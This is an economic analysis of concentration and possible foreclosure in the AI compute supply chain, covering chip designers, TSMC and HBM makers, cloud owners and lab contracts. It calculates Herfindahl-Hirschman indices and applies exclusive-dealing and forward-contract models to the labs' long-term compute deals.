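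Anthropic is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres, according to IBTimes UK. Much of its compute comes from cloud providers and from SpaceX, so its pledge may leave out a large part of the power it uses. Neither lab has published figures that would let an outsider check what it has paid.

The promise to use less power at peak times could be the most valuable one, because power is short only in the hours of highest demand. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%. For a gigawatt site that costs $8.5 billion a year to run, sitting idle for 0.25% of the year would waste about $21 million, far less than the $119 million capacity charge.

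The labs would take a bigger risk than this suggests. Under PJM's proposal, a site that fails to cut its demand when told to loses the service for 120 days. If it had no other source of power, it would waste about $2.8 billion of computing capacity per gigawatt, and a lab with take-or-pay contracts might have to keep paying for the idle chips.

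## Calculating concentration at each layer

How badly a shortage hurts buyers depends partly on how many sellers they can turn to. Economists usually measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ², with each share s in percent

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so small firms add little to it. A monopolist scores 100² = 10,000, two equal firms 5,000 and ten equal firms 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Jon Peddie Research found 151 companies offering AI processors in the second quarter of 2026, according to GfxSpeak's *JPR releases Q2’26 AIP Quarterly Update report*. If they all sold the same amount, the HHI would be 66. With their actual shares it is in the thousands, and the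 exact figure depends mostly on which sales are counted.

### What counts as the market

Competition authorities usually begin with a narrow group of products, such as GPUs, and ask whether one company that controlled the whole group could profitably raise its price by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to something else, the group is too narrow, so the authority adds the nearest substitute and asks again. How many is too many depends on the profit margin, because the seller loses the margin on each customer who leaves and gains the extra 5% on each one who stays:

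Largest share of sales the seller can afford to lose = price rise ÷ (price rise + margin)

At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, a 5% price increase becomes unprofitable if it loses Nvidia more than 5 ÷ (5 + 75) ≈ 6% of its sales. Nvidia's revenue is about $460 billion a year, so 6% is roughly $29 billion. Anthropic's five-year lease of TPUs alone costs $25 billion a year. A few customers of that size could determine whether TPUs belong in the same market as GPUs, if a 5% price difference would make them switch, but nobody outside those companies knows whether it would.

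The test also assumes that today's price is competitive. If Nvidia already charges as much as its customers will bear, any further rise will drive some away, and the market will look wider than it is. Lawyers call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 US Supreme Court case about du Pont's cellophane.

For years Google rented out TPUs only through its own cloud, so customers who preferred them had to move their work to Google. TPUs still put pressure on Nvidia, because labs care what finished work costs, not who owns the chip. This restriction is also easing, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes TPUs as going to outside customers such as Anthropic from 2026.

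It is harder to decide whether to count the TPUs that Google keeps for its own use. Nobody else can buy or rent them, but without them Google would need millions more GPUs. It makes sense to count them when measuring how hard Nvidia has to compete for its largest customers, but they do little for a start-up whose code runs only on Nvidia's software. The largest customers and start-ups probably belong in separate markets, because Nvidia negotiates with the largest customers one by one and can offer them prices that nobody else gets.

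The law firm Mogin Law, writing in The National Law Review, suggests assessing compute for training and for inference separately. This would change the assessment of deals like Nvidia's with Groq, a start-up that makes chips only for inference. Groq licensed its technology to Nvidia and lost several executives to it. Groq was too small to affect the HHI in a market for all accelerators, but in a market for inference chips, Nvidia weakened a direct challenger.

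Buyers also pay for different things. A lab may order chips, a start-up may rent computing time, and a developer may look for a site with power. The market for sites is regional, since a campus in Ohio can't use a spare grid connection in Texas. Nobody publishes the market shares needed to calculate an HHI for sites, so the best substitute is probably PJM's market-power test, which its July auction failed.

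### Accelerator design

Published figures for Nvidia's share of accelerators run from 33% to 81%, mainly because they measure different things.

| Source and measure | Nvidia | Google | Amazon | AMD | HHI (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDC, undated, measure not stated | 81% | – | – | about 10% | about 6,700 |
| Epoch AI, computing power of all chips sold to end of 2025 | 65% | 20% | 5% | – | about 4,700 |
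| DIGITIMES, units shipped in 2026 | 49% | 22% | 9% | – | 2,900–3,100 |
| DIGITIMES, units forecast for 2027 | 33% | 31% | 12% | up to 7% | 2,200–2,400 |

(The ranges allow for the remaining sales going either to many tiny firms or to a few that are nearly as big as Amazon.)

The highest estimate, from the research firm IDC as cited by the broker GO Markets, puts the combined share of Nvidia and AMD at 91%. GO Markets doesn't state whether this is a share of revenue or units. The estimate leaves so little for Google and Amazon that it probably counts revenue, or excludes most of the chips they make for themselves.

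Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total for all designers at roughly 20 million. Google's TPUs accounted for almost 4 million and Amazon's Trainium2 for about 0.9 million (1.4 million chips at 0.66 each). That gives Nvidia a share of about 65%, Google's TPUs 20% and Trainium2 4.6%, and the sum of the squared shares is 65² + 20² + 4.6² ≈ 4,650. All the other designers together could add at most another 100 or so.

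These numbers are estimates and get revised. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36% after revising its assumptions about Google's production. Without that revision the HHI would be around 5,000, more than 300 points higher. Two months later Epoch AI cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Paper specifications also don't include memory and software, so one H100-equivalent of TPU computing power may do more or less real work than one of GPU computing power.

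The unit counts come from a forecast by analysts at DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, dated 1 December 2026 and cited in UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*. Units are the weakest measure, because a small chip counts the same as a large one. By Epoch AI's figures, a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system has almost four times the computing power of Amazon's Trainium2, so unit counts understate Nvidia's share and overstate Amazon's. Computing power is a better measure of who controls AI development, and revenue is a better measure of who has pricing power.

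Concentration also depends on the region measured. In mainland China, Nvidia had 34% of units in the first half of 2026 and Huawei 28%, according to an IDC report seen by Reuters and carried in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). With the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu at 7% and 4%, Cambricon at 5% and Hygon at 3%, the HHI is between 2,000 and 2,100. Nvidia's share there is nearly the same as in the 2027 world forecast, but Chinese buyers can get Huawei's chips and mostly can't get TPUs. The Chinese market is also hard to separate from the rest of the world. DIGITIMES estimates that Chinese customers account for 15–25% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, counting smuggled chips, Chinese-owned sites abroad and overseas rentals, while Nvidia reports 2.2%.

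### What the contracts of late 2025 changed

IDC's 81% and DIGITIMES' 33% are based on different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show that Nvidia's position collapsed. Epoch AI's 65% is a fair picture of the market before the contracts, because almost every chip it covers was sold before they could have had any effect. It can't be compared directly with the later unit counts either.

The cleanest comparison is between DIGITIMES' figures for 2026 and 2027. The table's 2026 shares are calculated from DIGITIMES' growth rates. Nvidia's forecast share for 2027 is 33.1% of 26 million chips, or 8.6 million. Growth of 11.7% means it shipped about 7.7 million in 2026, or 49% of 15.8 million. DIGITIMES cut its forecast of Nvidia's 2027 shipments by 500,000 because of new US export rules, which lowered the growth rate by 6.5 percentage points. Dividing 500,000 by 0.065 also gives about 7.7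 million for 2026.

The export rules explain very little of the fall in Nvidia's share. With the 500,000 chips restored, Nvidia's share in 2027 would be 34%. The rest of the fall comes from other designers growing faster than Nvidia, which is also still growing.

Google gains the most. DIGITIMES expects its shipments to rise by 134% to more than 8 million, partly because of purchases by Anthropic and Meta. The October 2025 agreement for up to a million TPUs gives a rough upper limit on the effect of one contract. If Google had delivered all of them in 2026, and would not have made them otherwise, its share that year would have been 16% without the deal and 22% with it. The true effect is surely smaller, because Google's own researchers were short of chips and would have used many of them.

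Broadcom gains along with Google, but giving it a separate share would count the same TPUs twice. Epoch AI explains that Broadcom does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Broadcom has moved closer to being a seller in its own right since it began leasing equipment to Anthropic, and an authority might reasonably assign the leased TPUs to Broadcom.

Amazon's share rises from about 9% to 12%, and most of that depends on Anthropic, which may have used around 58% of all Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025. This dependence predates the big contracts of autumn 2025, which sped up a shift that was already under way. In the third quarter of 2025, according to Converge Digest, the research firm Dell'Oro already reported a surge in Google's and Amazon's custom chips, partly because of cloud agreements with Anthropic and Meta.

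The evidence on AMD is mixed. GO Markets relays estimates that AMD has about 10% of the market, up from low single digits two years earlier. But AMD shipped its first chips under the OpenAI and Meta agreements only in September 2026, so those deliveries can explain almost none of that gain. For 2027, DIGITIMES puts custom chips at about 60% of units and Nvidia at 33%, which leaves at most 7% for AMD. AMD's share will rise if it delivers on both six-gigawatt agreements, but the shipment figures don't show a rise yet.

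By contrast, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, June 2026) describes Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training into inference, where custom chips were expected to do best. The two accounts are compatible if Nvidia was winning inference customers who don't make their own chips while Google and Amazon filled their data centres with their own. Either way, the 2027 figures are a forecast.

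### Fabrication and memory

TSMC makes the accelerators for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. For those chips, the HHI for leading-edge fabrication is close to 10,000, and no contract between a lab and a designer changes that. The HHI for all contract chipmaking is about 5,000, based on TrendForce's figures for the second quarter of 2025, which gave TSMC about 70% of the industry's revenue and Samsung, the next largest, 7%. The narrower market is the relevant one for a lab, because a factory that makes chips for cars can't make an accelerator.

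HBM has only three significant makers, so its HHI can't be much below 3,333, the value if each had a third. Counterpoint Research's shares of shipments for the second quarter of 2025 were 62% for SK Hynix, 21% for Micron and 17% for Samsung:

62² + 21² + 17² = 3,844 + 441 + 289 = 4,574

Samsung was still waiting for Nvidia to approve its latest HBM at that point, so the shares have probably become more even since.

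The companies that buy these inputs are concentrated too. Morgan Stanley's mid-2025 forecast of how TSMC would divide its 2026 packaging capacity among customers gives an HHI of about 3,950. An authority could check this figure against Epoch AI's estimates of how much of the world's advanced logic, HBM and packaging capacity each large chip designer used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

A contract that moves orders from Nvidia to Google can therefore lower concentration in chip design while leaving the fabrication layer unchanged. Small designers might even end up with less capacity. One DIGITIMES analyst said that Google's volume lets it reserve Taiwanese manufacturing, packaging and substrate capacity through Broadcom and MediaTek, and that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can't do this as smoothly.

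### Owning and renting compute

The five largest US hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The contracts of late 2025 can't have caused this rise, because the chips they covered arrived later. Google alone had about 25%, or some 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. The squares of the five companies' percentage shares sum to an HHI of about 1,250, the lowest of any layer so far.

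That number includes chips nobody can rent. Meta rents out almost none of its own, and Google says only about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Excluding Meta's chips and half of Google's, the four large clouds have about 9.5 million H100-equivalents. If they were the whole market, the HHI would be about 2,800. Neoclouds and other owners hold up to about 4 million more, and if all of those were for rent and spread over many small companies, the HHI would be about 1,400. The true value is somewhere in between. Ordinary cloud statistics are little help because they include storage and standard servers. Synergy Research's revenue shares for the third quarter of 2025 (29% for Amazon, 20% for Microsoft, 13% for Google) give an HHI of about 1,450 and put Amazon far ahead, although it has less AI computing power than Microsoft.

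Long contracts make even the rental figure too optimistic. A chip that Microsoft has promised to OpenAI until 2030 counts towards Microsoft's share of the rental market but isn't available to anyone else. A better measure for a new customer would use only the capacity that comes free within, say, a year, but no cloud company publishes that figure.

Epoch AI also counts all TPUs as Google's, which worked while Google was the only company buying them. Anthropic will use the TPUs in Broadcom's $63 billion deal, but a new financing company will own them. Counting them as Google's would overstate its control, and counting them as the financing company's would list a large owner that makes no decisions about compute.

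### The buyers

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tracks signed contracts for AI computing power. The largest buyers are OpenAI, with $730.4 billion in contracts, and Anthropic, with $671.5 billion, followed by Microsoft with $70.9 billion and Meta with $65.2 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic look much smaller when measured by their actual use of compute.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | HHI (calculated) |
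| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed contracts, November 2026 | 47% | 43% | about 4,000 |
| Compute used by five frontier labs, December 2025 | 28% | 19% | about 2,200 |
| All AI compute in operation, December 2025 | 11% | 7% | at least 325 |

The middle row uses the medians in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's lab and 0.62 million for SpaceX's. The resulting score is close to the 2,000 that five equal labs would have, so compute was divided fairly evenly among them, though DeepMind's true figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The last row divides the same numbers by the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were running at the time. Much of the rest went to recommendation systems, smaller AI companies and uses other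 than language models.

AIStockWire's 89% is so much higher partly because Google and Meta mostly use chips they own, which require no compute contract, so the tracker leaves out much of the compute of OpenAI's and Anthropic's main competitors. It also adds up payments due over a decade at face value, including "up to" ceilings. The ledger may count some chips twice, because Microsoft may rent some of its $70.9 billion of capacity to resell it, although AIStockWire keeps data-centre leases ($201 billion) in a separate table.

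Differences in disclosure also distort the ledger, which marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and none of any other buyer's, since most of OpenAI's cancellation terms are undisclosed. Counting only contracts known to be non-cancelable would give Anthropic 100% of the market and an HHI of 10,000, only because it had to publish a prospectus.

The 89% is best read as a forecast of who will rent new capacity, while the share of operating compute describes the present. The gap between them should narrow. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own compute every year while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80% in five. Epoch AI doesn't expect this growth to continue smoothly, because sustaining it would require the whole chip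 industry to speed up.

A supplier's direct customers may themselves rely on only a few buyers, so counting direct customers can understate concentration. Nvidia sells mostly to cloud and server companies, but it warned in its latest annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from those customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI. Suppliers further down the chain can depend heavily on the labs. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, found that the labs' largest commitments were 9.9 times the supplier's annual revenue for Oracle and 3,133 times for Nscale.

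Concentrated buyers can get better terms, as AMD's warrants show, and a supplier that depends on one of them would find it hard to refuse. But buyers also depend on their suppliers. Google and Amazon will provide 11 of the 14.8 gigawatts that Anthropic had contracted in the eleven months to September 2026, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). Even if the two split that equally, the HHI of Anthropic's suppliers would be at least 2,760.

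### Suppliers that own parts of rival labs

The ordinary HHI treats every firm as independent, but the labs share investors. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Encyclopedia of AI deals*. Both also own part of OpenAI. Amazon has promised up to $25 billion to Anthropic, according to NewsX's *AI Investment Rush*. It also planned to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI's funding round, according to Sci-Tech Today's *The AI Arms Race Just Shifted Into Overdrive* (2026). At that round's valuation of more than $850 billion, the full $50 billion would give Amazon a stake of just under 6%.

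A shareholder who owns parts of two competitors loses money in one when the other takes its customers, so it may prefer that they compete less. The modified HHI, which the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop set out in 2000, adds a term for this to the ordinary index. For each pair of competing firms:

Added points = share of A × share of B × (weight A gives to B's profit + weight B gives to A's profit)

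The weight that A gives to B's profit is a fraction. The numerator is each shareholder's votes in A times its stake in B, summed over all shareholders. The denominator is the same sum with stakes in A in place of stakes in B. If no shareholder with votes in A owns any of B, the weight is zero.

Take OpenAI and Anthropic, with 28.4% and 19.4% of the five labs' compute, and suppose one investor has 10% of the shares and votes in each. The result depends almost entirely on who owns the other 90%:

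- If a single different owner holds the other 90% of each lab, each weight is 0.1² ÷ (0.1² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.2%, and the index rises by about 13 points.
- If millions of small shareholders hold it, their squared stakes are close to zero, and each weight is 0.1² ÷ 0.1² = 100%. The index rises by about 1,100 points.

One of the main objections to the formula is that it in effect treats the largest shareholder as controlling a company whenever the other shareholders are small. A 10% shareholder has influence, but few would claim that it makes OpenAI's managers care as much about Anthropic's profit as about OpenAI's.

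The evidence from other industries is contested too. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) estimated that common ownership, with the same investment funds holding large stakes in competing US airlines, had raised ticket prices by 3–7%. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) reworked the data and concluded that the link came from the airlines' market shares, which are also part of the index, and not from who owned them. An index that includes market shares will tend to move with prices for reasons unrelated to ownership.

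At the lab layer, suppliers hold mostly non-voting shares in Anthropic, so the index gives them zero weight in Anthropic's decisions and adds no points on Anthropic's side. A non-voting stake can still affect the company that holds it. If Google, which trains its own models, held a non-voting 10% stake in Anthropic, it would get back a tenth of the profit on any customer it lost to Anthropic, and the index would rise by 0.10 × 25.8 × 19.4 ≈ 50 points.

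Nvidia fits the formula least well. It doesn't compete with either lab to sell chatbots, and it earns far more from selling them chips than it is likely to earn from its shares in them. If the two labs competed less and sold less AI, they would need fewer chips, so Nvidia has good reason to want them to keep competing. A separate worry is that it might favour the labs it partly owns when chips are short.

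## Testing whether the contracts shut rivals out

A supplier that owns part of one lab may favour it when chips run short, and no concentration index can detect that. Economists call this harm foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of supplies or customers they need to compete. A market with an HHI of 5,000 can have no foreclosure, and a contract signed today can foreclose a rival in 2028 without changing this year's HHI.

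For most of the twentieth century, US courts treated exclusive contracts harshly. In the early 1950s, Chicago school economists began to argue that a seller can't profit by paying customers not to buy from rivals. In an example from *Module 8*, Georgiadis's lecture notes on vertical contracts, a monopoly price would cost a customer 12 but earn the seller only 9, because the customer buys less at the higher price. The seller would have to pay the customer 12 to sign an exclusive contract that is worth only 9 to the seller. If the argument holds, customers who sign must be getting something else they value, such as a lower price or a reliable supply. Later economists found conditions under which the argument fails, and most of these can be checked against the facts about compute.

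### A penalty for leaving

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in 1987 that a buyer and a seller can both accept an exclusionary contract if a future rival bears the cost. In an example from the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a buyer values one unit of a good at 1, and the existing seller can make it for 1/2. A rival may appear later, and its production cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

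Without a contract, a rival with a cost below 1/2 enters and sells at 1/2, so the buyer gains 1/2. If the rival's cost is higher, the existing seller charges 1 and the buyer gains nothing. The buyer's expected gain is therefore 1/4, and it will sign any contract priced at 3/4 or less.

Now the seller offers a price of 3/4, with damages of 1/2 if the buyer goes elsewhere. To win the buyer, a rival has to charge no more than 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. Only rivals with costs below 1/4 enter, so the chance of entry falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The expected gains, calculated from the example, are:

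| | No contract | Price 3/4, damages 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer | 8/32 | 8/32 |
| Existing seller | 8/32 | 10/32 |
| Rival | 4/32 | 1/32 |
| Total | 20/32 | 19/32 |

The lost 1/32 comes from rivals with costs between 1/4 and 1/2, which could have made the good more cheaply than the existing seller but stayed out.

A take-or-pay contract is stricter than this. A customer that leaves still owes the whole price, so the damages are 3/4 and a rival would have to give its product away. No rival enters, so the seller never collects damages, and its expected gain falls back to 8/32, the same as with no contract. A seller that only wanted to profit from the penalty would choose a milder one than Amazon's contract with Anthropic contains. Full take-or-pay makes more sense as protection for a supplier that has to build before it gets paid.

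The buyer in the example also needs only one unit, whereas a lab needs more every year. Anthropic expects to have over 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027, according to The Indian Express. Its minimum commitment to Amazon doesn't limit what it spends elsewhere, so other suppliers can compete for the additional demand.

A rival with a good enough chip can even win work that a lab has already paid to run on another chip. Suppose an hour on the committed chip is worth $10 to a lab, and an hour on the rival's chip is worth $25. The lab would pay up to $15 to use the rival's chip instead. If the rival's chip were equally good and only cheaper, the lab would not switch, because the committed hour costs it nothing extra. Georgiadis argues more generally that contracts for fixed quantities can keep out a cheaper entrant but may fail against one with a better product. Accelerators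 improve quickly, which makes long contracts less effective at shutting out rivals.

A buyer and seller can also renegotiate their contract when a better offer arrives. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, found that Aghion and Bolton's result fails when the parties can renegotiate, but holds again if the seller must also invest for the buyer. Compute suppliers invest heavily, so the possibility of renegotiation doesn't rule out that their contracts exclude rivals. In practice, renegotiation has opened the market but also committed the buyer to further purchases. For example, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's orders, and OpenAI promised it another $250 billion of them.

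*Efficient Exclusion* (2010) extends the model to many potential entrants, each of which must pay to enter. A breach penalty is then less attractive to the buyer and seller because it discourages some entrants from trying.

### Buyers who sign because others will

*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) proposes a different route to exclusion. If a rival needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs, each customer that signs with the existing seller makes the others less likely to get an alternative supplier. In the paper's example, there are 100 customers and the rival needs 15. An existing seller that signs up 86 leaves only 14, too few for the rival to enter. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing, and may do so without compensation.

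This can happen even when customers are well informed. Suppose the seller needs 90 of 100 signatures, earns 10 from each customer if it keeps its monopoly, and must pay 14 to a customer whose refusal could let the rival in. Paying all 90 would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it would earn. But if it approaches customers one at a time and pays the first 70 a total of 980, it needs only 20 more signatures, which would cost at most 280 and secure another 300 of profit. The remaining customers can see that it will get those signatures, so they sign without payment, and the seller spends 980 to earn 1,000.

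Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston (2000) analysed exclusion when the seller can offer different customers different terms. In Georgiadis's version there are three customers, and a rival needs two of them. The seller pays 12 each to two customers and earns 9 from each of the three, for a profit of 3 × 9 − 2 × 12 = 3. The laboratory study *Naked Exclusion: An Experimental Study of Contracts with Externalities* found that letting buyers talk beforehand weakened exclusion when the seller had to treat them alike, but that exclusion became more frequent when the seller could also offer them different terms. Chip makers negotiate with their largest customers one by one, which is closer to the case where terms can differ.

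The theory depends on how large a rival has to be to operate efficiently. Whinston called economies of scale "one of the central factual questions" in such cases, as *Exclusive Contracts with Cournot Competition* (2020) quotes him. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1998), in a later paper also called *Naked Exclusion*, add that the existing seller's market share doesn't matter. Their theory doesn't apply if the seller has 70% of the market but a rival could operate efficiently with 10%.

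The minimum scale for accelerators is large in dollars but may be small as a share of the market. OpenAI's $20 billion order gave Cerebras a business, and Anthropic used more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025. If one frontier lab is enough to sustain a new design, a seller that wanted to exclude that design would have to sign exclusive contracts with nearly every frontier lab. No published contract requires exclusivity. Cerebras may still fail, and its survival on one large order would be much better evidence that one lab is enough than the order itself.

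It also costs more to exclude a rival that has already entered, because customers can buy from it immediately and want payment for giving that up. AMD, Google and Amazon have all entered, but a dominant seller might still try to stop them growing. White's *Naked Exclusion by a Dominant Supplier* discusses a model in which exclusive contracts limit a rival's expansion even though the rival has no entry costs to cover.

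### Buying up an input

Thomas Krattenmaker and Steven Salop argued in 1986 that a firm can weaken its competitors by tying up their suppliers. Rasmusen and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work on "overbuying", in which a firm buys more of a scarce input than it needs in order to raise the input's price. This is profitable if the market price of the final product rises by more than the firm's own average cost.

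A lab with long contracts could be in that position. Suppose it has 90% of its compute at fixed prices and rents the rest by the month, while a smaller competitor rents all of its compute by the month. If the rental price rises by $1 an hour, the large lab's average cost rises by 10 cents and the competitor's by $1. If the competitor passes on the whole increase, the large lab can also raise its price by $1 and earn 90 cents more per hour, minus what it spent on chips it didn't need.

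The first condition is met until about 2028, because the supply of packaging and memory barely responds to price. Smaller labs are more exposed to short-term prices than large ones, but Anthropic also rents some compute on short terms, so it would have paid part of any price increase it caused. There is also little sign that Anthropic bought chips it didn't need.

The same test applies to Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments, much of it for memory. These commitments leave less supply for competitors, but Business Standard reports that Nvidia still sells every AI chip it can make. Nvidia therefore appears to use the parts it orders, and ordinary demand is enough to explain the orders. Shutting rivals out would also require suppliers to pass up profit, because a memory maker gains from having several large customers and would want compensation for helping one of them weaken the others.

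### How much of 2027's capacity is already reserved

How much the contracts can limit rivals depends on the share of new capacity they leave available. Nobody publishes that share for 2027, but a rough estimate can start from DIGITIMES' forecast of 26 million accelerators. The estimate uses the earlier power figures for Nvidia's GB200 and Vera Rubin systems and for Google's deal with Anthropic.

| Chips forecast for 2027 | Units | Power per chip | Gigawatts |
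| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 8.6 million | 2.9–3.9 kW | 25–34 |
| Google, Amazon and other custom chips | 15.6 million | about 1 kW | about 16 |
| AMD | up to 1.8 million | 2.9–3.9 kW (assumed) | up to 5–7 |
| Total | 26 million | | roughly 45–55 |

Estimating Nvidia's part from its own orders gives a similar result. Nvidia expects to use $203 billion of its commitments in the year to January 2028. At its current margin, that would support about $800 billion of sales, or about 25 gigawatts at Foxconn's price for Vera Rubin racks. Both methods measure chips shipped, some of which will wait for a building or a grid connection.

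If Anthropic doubles its capacity as planned, it will add about 3.5 gigawatts, or 7% of a 50-gigawatt total. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable plan, but its contracts are worth slightly more than Anthropic's, so it might add 3.5 to 7 gigawatts. Together, the two labs would then take 14–21% of the new capacity.

Most of the rest also has a user already. The reported supply for short leases is at most 3.9 gigawatts, even if SpaceX rents out all of its planned 3 gigawatts that way. This is 8% of the total, or 10–13% excluding custom chips, which their designers mostly keep or pre-sell. Hyperscalers will rent some of their share to smaller customers, but none discloses how much.

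Probably 80–90% of the capacity arriving in 2027 is already reserved, either by an outside customer or by its owner. The upper end fits SemiAnalysis' finding that nearly all new chips in 2026 went into contracts of around five years. The estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points, and it doesn't show that the contracts caused the shortage. Google and Meta would use most of their own chips even if long-term contracts didn't exist.

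### Why long contracts can add supply

The same contracts can make a market larger by encouraging investment. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, compared 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities and found that the two sides committed for longer when an investment depended more on one partner. A power station built beside a mine has nowhere else to buy cheap coal, and the mine has no other nearby customer. Without a long contract, either could wait until the other had built and then demand a better price, so neither might build.

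Some compute investments resemble the mine. Anthropic helps design data centres that other companies build and operate, and a building designed for its mix of chips would suit another tenant less well. TPUs also have fewer possible users than Nvidia's chips. If this specialisation were the main reason for long contracts, those for TPUs would run much longer than those for Nvidia's chips. But Anthropic's commitments to Google and its rental of Nvidia chips from Nscale both run to 2033, and its contract with Lambda runs to 2034.

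The suppliers' need to borrow explains the contracts' lengths much better. Nscale and Lambda, young companies whose lenders want a customer's promise to pay, have long contracts. SpaceX, which says new compute pays for itself in less than a year, rents out Nvidia chips on 90 days' notice. This pattern still supports the idea that the contracts make investment possible, though through a different mechanism from the one Joskow studied.

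A lab may also sign early just to secure chips. Amodei described the compute Anthropic might need as a "cone of uncertainty", so wide that it is hard to avoid a mistake. *Incomplete Contracts, Vertical Integration, and Supply Assurance* (Bolton and Whinston, 1993) studies firms that compete for an input in limited supply. A firm that merges with its supplier worries less about shortages, but the merger may make other firms worry more. A long reservation can also make other buyers worry more about shortages.

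Suppose two labs share a supply of 150 units, and each is equally likely to need 50 or 100, independently of the other. Without reservations, they run short only if both need 100, so the average shortage is 50 × 1/4 = 12.5 units. If one lab reserves 100 and keeps its spare units idle, the other runs short whenever it needs 100, and the average shortage doubles to 25. If the first lab resells what it doesn't need, the average is 12.5 again, but the second lab bears all of it. Reservations therefore waste supply when the buyer can't resell its spare units, and otherwise mostly change who bears the risk.

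Contracts signed in advance can also push sellers to produce more, as Blaise Allaz and Jean-Luc Vila argued in *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency* (1993). *The Role of Observability in Futures Markets* (Ferreira, 2001) works through their simplest case, in which two firms have no production costs, the price is 1 minus their total output, and a fully competitive market would produce 1.

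| | Total output | Price | Profit of each firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither sells in advance | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.111 |
| One sells in advance | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.125 for that firm, 0.063 for the other |
| Both sell in advance | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0.080 |

A firm normally holds back output because selling more lowers the price on everything it sells. Once it has sold part of its output at an agreed price, a lower market price no longer reduces what it earns on that part, so it produces more. Each firm gains by selling in advance whether or not its rival does, but when both do, they end up worse off and their customers gain. As the number of rounds of advance sales grows, output approaches the competitive level.

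This argument also holds only under certain conditions. According to Ferreira, Hughes and Kao (1997) found that output falls back to 2/3 if the firms can't see each other's advance sales. He disputes that conclusion, and in his own versions of the model, where buyers set the advance price and firms can observe it, output is at least 4/5. The gigawatts in AI contracts are often public, though the prices usually aren't. Firms that compete year after year might also use advance sales to punish a competitor that cuts its price, which would help them keep prices high.

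The most serious difficulty is capacity, because a chip designer can't respond to advance orders by producing more in 2027 if TSMC and the memory makers have no more to sell. Advance orders could still increase output of chips for 2029 and later, since designers have time to reserve more wafers and factories can expand.

### Chip makers seeking customers

Nvidia's competitors found large customers in 2025 and 2026. AMD, Cerebras, Marvell and Qualcomm all gave customers warrants to win their business, and the terms published so far reward larger purchases without limiting what customers buy from other suppliers. In the exclusion models, the established seller pays the largest buyers because their orders determine whether a rival can reach a workable size. Here the challengers paid, which fits the argument that advance orders make entry possible. Nvidia also has little reason to pay for exclusivity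 while it sells everything it makes.

Competition among the labs may help new chip makers too. Georgiadis describes a case where one buyer without an exclusive contract gets a cheaper input and takes customers from all its competitors. An established seller would have to pay every buyer enough to give up the chance of doing this. If OpenAI could serve ChatGPT much more cheaply on Cerebras's chips, the other labs would soon want something similar.

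A new designer will have more trouble getting chips made. It would have to share the remainder of TSMC's packaging capacity, about 14% in Morgan Stanley's forecast, with Amazon and others. An order from a lab helps only if the designer can get the wafers and memory to fill it. The facts therefore favour the efficiency arguments about contracts with customers, but they support the concern that contracts with suppliers tie up inputs, at least until new factories open.

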